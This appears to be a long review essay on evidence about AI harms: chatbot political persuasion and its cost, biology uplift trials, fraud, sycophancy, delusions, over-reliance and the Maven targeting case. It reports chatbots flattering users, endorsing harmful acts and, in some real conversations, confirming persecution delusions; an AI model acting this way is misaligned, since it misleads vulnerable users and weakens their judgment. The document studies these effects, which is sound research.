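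Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI and political persuasion will probably prove exaggerated. They expect that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They think AI is more likely to reinforce people's habits than to transform them. They see greater danger in AI making surveillance and content production cheaper for groups that previously lacked the means, and in states building their preferred narratives into the technology.

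Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, gives a quantitative reason for similar doubts. The influence of a message depends on how many people it reaches and on how much it affects each of them:

people influenced = people who receive the message × effect per person

Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. A message's influence therefore usually depends more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is. Laboratory experiments that make every participant read the message hold exposure, the more important factor, constant.

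Suppose a campaign shows a million people an invitation to chat with a bot, while its rival shows a different million a video advert they can't skip. The figures below come from a study by Chen and colleagues, described in the next part. In that study, 73 of 8,253 people who saw an invitation had a conversation of at least two messages. The lasting effect of 5 percentage points per conversation comes from their survey experiment, and the advert's effect is their most pessimistic assumption.

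| | Invitation to chat | Video advert |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who receive the full message | About 8,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Lasting effect on those people | 5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Voters persuaded | About 440 | 500 |

The conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as the advert but wins fewer votes because too few people accept the invitation to talk. If twice as many accepted, it would easily win more votes than the advert.

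### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what it would cost a campaign to persuade one voter with a chatbot. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign adverts. The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. Inviting people on Meta's platforms without paying them cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, cost about $2.39. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, persuading one voter would take 20 conversations and cost $48 to $74, compared with an estimated $100 for ordinary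 video adverts.

The apparent cost advantage of chatbots depends on two very different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would be just as effective outside the survey as in it, while an advert would keep only 1% of its effect. They deliberately used the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of adverts to about $7 per voter. Adverts would be cheaper than every chatbot estimate if they kept just over 2% of their effect. The $100 figure also uses a price of $50 per thousand views, which practitioners reported from the 2024 election, whereas Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10.

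Chatbot campaigns are also limited by how many people they can reach. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet have much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them.

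The models have since improved. In the 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On an immigration policy, the first four raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. When they argued against a higher minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advert blank, so the estimate was adapted from the earlier study. A more persuasive conversation lowers the cost per voter, provided the effect lasts. But the follow-up did not measure how many people would agree to talk, which was the main obstacle in 2025.

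### People who already talk to a chatbot every day

Users come to a popular chatbot on their own, and some ask it about politics, so the company behind it doesn't have to find people and interest them in a conversation, as an outside campaign does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could influence a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. Nyhan and colleagues raise a similar concern about states that control AI development. Some campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters without waiting for voters to approach them.

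Daily use removes only part of the exposure limit. A person who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe sees no political argument, and would probably be annoyed to get one. The largest effects came from long exchanges about a single issue, which people who avoid political news will seldom start. But users do ask for advice about money, health or shopping, so a seller who can pay for a recommendation there doesn't need to compete for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study of commercial persuasion by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases.

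Regular users also have many conversations. If each one has a small effect that fades, frequent repetition might sustain that effect or even increase it, but experiments so far have mostly measured a single conversation or a few on different issues. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

The evidence on influence is thinnest for conversations in which a user wants information and the chatbot has no instruction to persuade. Potter and colleagues in 2024, and Yousefi and Madsen in 2026, studied how chatbots affect political attitudes in such conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite both for the claim that ordinary exchanges can shift people's views. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that chatbots also increase political knowledge, as effectively as people's own internet searches do.

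A slight bias in a chatbot's answers, like a rare harm, would be hard to detect and could still matter. Suppose that 20 million voters discuss an election with the same chatbot, and its bias changes the vote of one in every thousand. That is 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. In an experiment with 5,000 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the result by about one percentage point, ten times the effect of the bias.

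The chatbot's effect also depends on what those 20,000 voters would have done without it. Some would have searched the web or asked a relative, others would have watched a partisan video, and many would have looked at nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. If the chatbot replaced a more misleading source, the voters might be better informed as a result.

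## Whether chatbots enable malicious people to do what they otherwise could not

Someone who already wants to hurt people doesn't need persuading, but may lack the means. If Smith is right that a determined terrorist would have found correct instructions anyway, a chatbot is only a faster search engine. But it may work more like a tutor, suggesting what to try next when something goes wrong, so that people finish tasks they would have abandoned if they could only search. Researchers have tested this mostly in biology, because a successful biological attack could kill a great many people. They give volunteers harmless tasks that require some of the skills needed for an attack.

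### Uplift and the comparison group

*Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when given a model, compared with the next best resource:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the rate with the other resource. Suppose that 30% of beginners complete a task with a model, 5% with a textbook, 25% with the internet and 60% with an experienced colleague beside them. The model's uplift is then 25 percentage points over the textbook, 5 over the internet and minus 30 over the colleague. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. Anthropic argues for comparing models with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

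Researchers also report uplift as a ratio, p₁/p₀, and the two measures can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate but adds only one percentage point.

The internet has also become harder to use as a comparison, because search engines now display AI-written answers that researchers have to block. A trial that blocks these answers measures how much language models as a whole have added, rather than the contribution of one more chatbot.

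### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of people doing physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

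Three core tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants made only a harmless one. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The rates for individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

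| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in keeping cells alive, which its members also managed about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). That result is suggestive, but it is one of several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance.

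The trial's conditions should, if anything, have made the models look more useful. Participants in both groups could read online forums but could not post on them or email anyone for help. Outside the trial, a beginner without a chatbot could ask a stranger, so the internet group had less help available than most people have at home.

### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the model group. The trial's P value of 0.759 means that if the models had made no difference, at least four of the nine would have been in the model group about three times in four by chance. It does not mean there is a 76% probability that the models were useless. The model group would have finished ahead if two more of its members had succeeded.

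Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the completion rate by 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters to an increase of about two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. The result is strong evidence against an effect that large but weak evidence against a smaller one. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 27% chance of missing even a tripling of the odds.

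Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability between participants. It estimated that participants with language models succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet group's rate, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the language models helped at least somewhat. This estimate is more informative than the main result because it draws on tasks in which dozens of people succeeded. But the researchers chose this analysis after they saw how few people had finished, and it assumes that how much language models help with one task is evidence of how much they help with another. For beginners using the models of 2025, a modest benefit is most likely, and a success rate more than about 2.6 times the internet group's looks unlikely.

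The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

### The same question at a computer

Models made a much bigger difference on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology training difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Those using models outscored experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets with expert results.

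Zhang and colleagues summarise this by writing that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 evidently is one too, since a rise from 5% to a little over 17% multiplies accuracy by about three and a half. That is still a large effect, but comparing 4.16 with the 1.42 from the laboratory doesn't show that it was three times as big, because 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, not odds. The tasks also differed, and Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written questions with those from laboratory work.

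This is the most direct test of Smith's claim, and the results mostly contradict it. People with internet access and hours to spare answered about one problem in twenty correctly. If models only saved time, these people should have caught up. The information may well have existed somewhere, but they could not find it, or could not use it when they did.

The results on one problem set support Smith, though. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper on which the set was based, and people with models scored 53.4%, while those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search, which the models might otherwise have helped with. The comparison is imperfect because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

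Earlier studies had found much less benefit from using a model. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 at most slightly improved the accuracy of answers about biological threats, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. Those studies used weaker models and required whole plans, which can fail because of one bad step, whereas each question on a test is marked separately.

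### Why knowing is not doing

A beginner can read a correct instruction and still carry it out badly. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Beginners also have trouble spotting wrong answers and may not know what to ask. Although models can interpret photographs of an experiment, 40% of the model group never uploaded one. Participants who used the models more were no better at keeping cells alive, and the group found the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

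*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience in biology, tried to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that the model helped. The researchers' observations are more useful. While they were preparing the study, volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The later version seemed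 to fix this, but participants complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

Part of the gap between knowing and doing came from the text itself. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the conversations and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. It focuses on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had chosen both the right materials and a method that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished the task.

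This figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, since people who made the right choice may also have been more capable at the bench, and 17 of the 29 still failed. But the reanalysis suggests that manual skill was not the only barrier, so better text from later models could make success more likely. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2025 often gave wrong advice, while those of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

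Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience never did much to prevent misuse. They say a beginner can learn the manual skills in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse mainly require the manual skills. They point out that thousands of students, some still at school, compete every year in engineering living organisms.

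The trial only partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to depend on a mentor. But a lone attacker lacks the teachers that students in competitions have. Hong and colleagues' participants had no teacher either, and about 94% of them failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even in a laboratory that someone else had paid for, stocked and set up.

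### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of the share completing all core tasks | Internet only | With models |
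|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They mainly overestimated beginners in general, expecting them to do far better than they did, with or without a model. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. The superforecasters' forecast was close to the internet group's actual success rate, but they expected the models to double that rate.

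Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them did not change their estimate, and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold increase in beginners' success would roughly double the risk, which suggests they thought most of the risk came from other sources.

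The forecasters may have relied too heavily on the trial. When asked what a repeat with 2026 models would show, they gave a median success rate of 7% for the model group, and half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, that range amounts to about one participant, and the original result was far less precise. The forecasters also answered before the reanalysis of the models' bad advice, which gives a reason to expect a higher success rate.

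### Experts may gain more than beginners

Beginners may be the wrong people to study, even though they are easy to recruit and match a common fear. A trained biologist can ask a precise question, notice a bad answer and act on a good one, and may be held up by a single gap in their knowledge. Past attackers have often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. If experts can get useful help from a new model before beginners can, a policy that takes effect only after a trial shows beginners succeeding will come late.

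The counterargument is that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose that a population has 500 million adults with no training in biology and 500,000 with extensive training, and that one person in five million in either group would attempt an attack. There would then be 100 untrained attackers and 0.1 trained ones. If a model raised the untrained attackers' chance of success from zero to one in 10,000, it would add 0.01 expected successful attacks. If it raised the trained attackers' chance from 10% to 30%, it would add 0.02. Helping experts adds only twice as much risk as helping beginners in this example, and small changes to the invented figures would reverse the order. Nobody knows the real figures.

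Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. They think lone attackers mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. States may gain least in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a small improvement could matter more for them. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also calls for trials with experts, but warns that these will be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define for a task nobody has done before. The trial with beginners cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was running.

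AI companies have begun to fill the gap themselves. Anthropic included two biology uplift trials in its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card, the participants were biologists with doctoral-level training but no expertise in weapons. *Section 2*, another part of the same summary, reports that average scores in the trial on planning virology work ranged from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Published accounts of the exact scores differ, but the group with the model was well ahead in all of them. In the second trial, on a catastrophic scenario, no participant produced a plan that the graders considered both much improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out.

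These trials measured planning, so they too leave a gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it, though the gap is probably smaller than it is for beginners. Anthropic was more worried about a later model, Claude Mythos 5. It treats the model as able to help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons but not new kinds, and says the judgment about new kinds is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic is assessing its own product, but this admission goes against its commercial interest.

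Some trained scientists also appear to take risky work to chatbots. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research with the potential for serious misuse. Cases like these alone don't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how far the scientists would have got without it.

### Fraud and malicious code

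Someone who asks a chatbot how to cause biological harm still has to do something difficult after it answers. A fraudulent email is ready to use as soon as the model writes it, and malicious code is nearly ready, so the difficulty of acting on the answer protects victims much less in these cases.

Good measurements of uplift are scarcer here. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing code that exploits security flaws. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. These tests measured what a model can do, so they support the claim that it could help an attacker. They don't show how much better a person would do with it than with a search engine and existing hacking tools. For fraud, the closest well-measured evidence is the contest between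 Claude and professional canvassers over charity donations, but it involved an honest cause and very small sums.

A success rate can also miss a chatbot's main effect, which may be to increase the number of attempts. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 messages a day and deceives one recipient in a hundred. With a chatbot drafting them, he sends 200 equally convincing messages a day. The uplift per message is zero, but he now deceives two people a day instead of one every five days. An agent that sent the messages itself could raise the number much further.

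## Harm in ordinary use, and how it grows with the number of users

Most people who consult a chatbot have innocent questions, about a rash, a job offer or a quarrel with a sister. Some get bad advice and follow it, some hear that they are right when they are wrong, and a few come to depend on the chatbot too much. Filters for malicious requests won't prevent this kind of harm, because these requests aren't malicious.

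### How readily chatbots take the user's side

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. People endorsed the action in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models did so 48% more often. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work without permission.

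The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since 49 is the average of the three gaps (48, 51 and 47), and a percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. It was zero because the researchers picked posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. On the general requests, the typical model took a clear side in only about 885 of 3,027 replies.

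Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how flattery affects people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

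Telling participants that an AI wrote a reply lowered their opinion of the reply but did not detectably weaken its effect. They also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. Training on such ratings would reward flattery, as Kenton and colleagues had feared.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and did not include a neutral chatbot, because they found that readers often took neutral replies for approval. The results show the difference between the two conditions, but not how far each moved people from where they started.

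### What turns up in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such exchanges happen in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could leave users with a distorted view of reality, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

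About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The most common cause was Claude validating what the user already believed, and making things up was less common. In some conversations, Claude answered stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait.

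Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had actually occurred. They found evidence that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and later said "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the chatbot to say so.

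The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that people like these replies outside the laboratory too.

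The percentages of users in distress below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are those percentages of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported four months later.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
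| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The first two rows count people who were in trouble while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. A telephone company that listened to its customers' calls would find many people in crisis too. The third row comes closer to a harm that the product might cause. Attachment can be harmless, but OpenAI counts only attachment that seems to come at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

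Small classifier errors can distort all such figures because the events are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is truly alarming, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations it would flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of its alarms would be false. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifier came within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

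### Delusions that a chatbot affirms

The most alarming reports concern people who lose touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot, and some of these cases have led to lawsuits. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had set off the episode. The chatbot may have made it worse or harder to treat, but a single case can't show how the man would have fared without the chatbot.

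Larger searches have the same difficulty. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients who seemed to have been harmed by using one, most often through worsened delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The count misses every patient whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots or write down the answer. The researchers say they have not shown causation, and that other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms.

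Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimates that roughly one person in 10,000 a year shows signs of psychosis linked to AI. The estimate comes from a survey of 4,156 readers, who reported 77 cases among people close to them. If each reader knew about 150 people well enough to notice, that is about one case per 8,000 people, which the post rounds to one in 10,000. The same method gave roughly correct answers for the share of people who have an identical twin or are called Michael, which makes the estimate more credible.

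Of the 60 people whose cases were clear enough to classify, 19 had already had a psychotic illness and another 19 had major risk factors, such as drug use. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas but were otherwise mostly well. Six had become fully psychotic with no known warning signs, and counting only these cases lowers the estimate to about one in 100,000 a year. But an existing illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Someone with bipolar disorder may stay well for years until a few nights of poor sleep set off an episode, and a chatbot that keeps them excited until dawn could also set one off.

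### Compared with what?

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that this omission can make a beneficial effect look harmful, or the reverse, as well as distort its size. His main example is the *Science* study. In one of its experiments, the critical chatbot had instructions to view the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and the human judgments came from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. After a real quarrel, most people would brood alone or talk to a spouse, friend or colleague, and a loyal friend may take their side even more readily than ChatGPT does.

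Tappin argues that the right way to judge chatbots' effect on society is to compare what people do with them to what they would have done without them. If friends take sides more readily than chatbots, even a flattering chatbot may leave people more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been.

His other examples show the same reversal or disappearance of an effect in published experiments.

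| Outcome | Alternative to the chatbot | How the chatbot compared |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Watching YouTube, or sitting with one's thoughts | Better |
| Loneliness | Talking to a stranger online | About the same |
| Symptoms of mental illness | A place on a waiting list | Better |
| Accurate beliefs about crime and vaccines | No new information | Better |
| Accurate beliefs about crime and vaccines | Searching the internet | About the same |
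| Accurate beliefs about science | Material written by experts | Mixed, sometimes worse |

The third row refers to Therabot, a therapy chatbot trained by experts. Its users improved over four weeks compared with people on a waiting list, but waiting for treatment may itself make people feel worse. The trial could not show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, although the publicity suggested it does. In the loneliness experiments, nobody compared the chatbot with an evening with friends. The longest experiment that Tappin describes lasted a week, so these studies can't show whether someone who talks to a chatbot every night gradually stops calling people.

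Tappin adds that the law has the same gap. The European Union's AI Act forbids manipulative systems that lead people to a harmful decision they would not otherwise have taken, but as far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what a regulator should assume the person would otherwise have done. He concedes that finding the right baseline is hard. Logs of people's online activity don't show what they would have done offline, and their own accounts are unreliable. The baseline can also change as more people use chatbots, because the friend someone would have called may be talking to a chatbot instead.

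### What survives the objection

The experiments on flattery are still useful evidence about how to build a chatbot. Tappin accepts that they measure the effect of a more flattering AI against a less flattering one. A developer choosing between two versions of a product needs that comparison. The developer doesn't need a comparison with the user's friends, because some version will go on sale either way. The size of the effect is less certain, since no company would sell a chatbot that condemns its users. The study fails Tappin's test as evidence that people now apologise less than they did before chatbots existed.

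The prevalence figures don't measure an effect, so they can't establish added harm. They help show where it might arise and how many people a change in the model's replies would reach.

One large trial used nearly the baseline Tappin asks for. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants either to use one of three models or to join a comparison group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Those with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The comparison group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. Both groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time.

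The result is limited because the participants were acting out someone else's illness and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. But even these older models had the medical knowledge to do well. When the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Much of that accuracy was lost in conversation, partly because participants left out important symptoms.

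The evidence so far doesn't settle whether personal advice from language models causes harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no different from the control group's. Because the control group had also talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether either group would have been better off talking to a friend or reading a book.

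### Whether the reader catches the mistakes

The sceptics' case relies on a person noticing that the text is wrong before it causes harm. In Bean and colleagues' trial, 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested in conversation were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants put in their final answers. Participants therefore filtered the suggestions only slightly better than if they had picked from them at random.

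People may not be able to tell that a chatbot is unreliable just by talking to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer tricky questions about physics, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. In the early conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they saw no answers, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

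Readers can act as a safeguard when mistakes show up quickly. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out the same evening. But a poor choice of pension may take 30 years to show, and someone who leaves a marriage on a chatbot's advice will never see how staying would have turned out.

A chatbot can also make people less aware of their own ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their model nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, 36% of answers were "I don't know" without AI and 6% with it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying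 people 10 cents for a correct answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI less and raised their accuracy to 17%. People with the same incentives but no AI got 33% right.

These experiments show what happens when advice fails, but they don't measure how often it does. Someone who has found a chatbot right nine times out of ten has fair reason to believe it the next time, especially when little is at stake. But this habit also means that people will be least watchful when a generally good system makes one of its rare mistakes. Higher stakes don't seem to make them more careful. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of people said they had followed advice that a model later rated as high-stakes. The figure is self-reported, and following the advice was mostly reasonable because harmful advice was rare. Nearly 60% of the people who had only chatted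 about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

A chatbot can persuade people to reject expert advice. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barriers. Most of those who first approved it changed their minds after a chatbot argued against the experts. The question had no right answer, though, and no group heard the same objections from a person. Some participants may have found the objections convincing, which can be a reasonable response.

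*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Readers can evidently reject an argument that looks weak. But because modern models rarely write badly, their false claims tend to look sound, and readers are much worse at rejecting those.

### The Maven case

The promise that a human makes the final decision matters most in war. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

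Maven is not a chatbot, and the cause of the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

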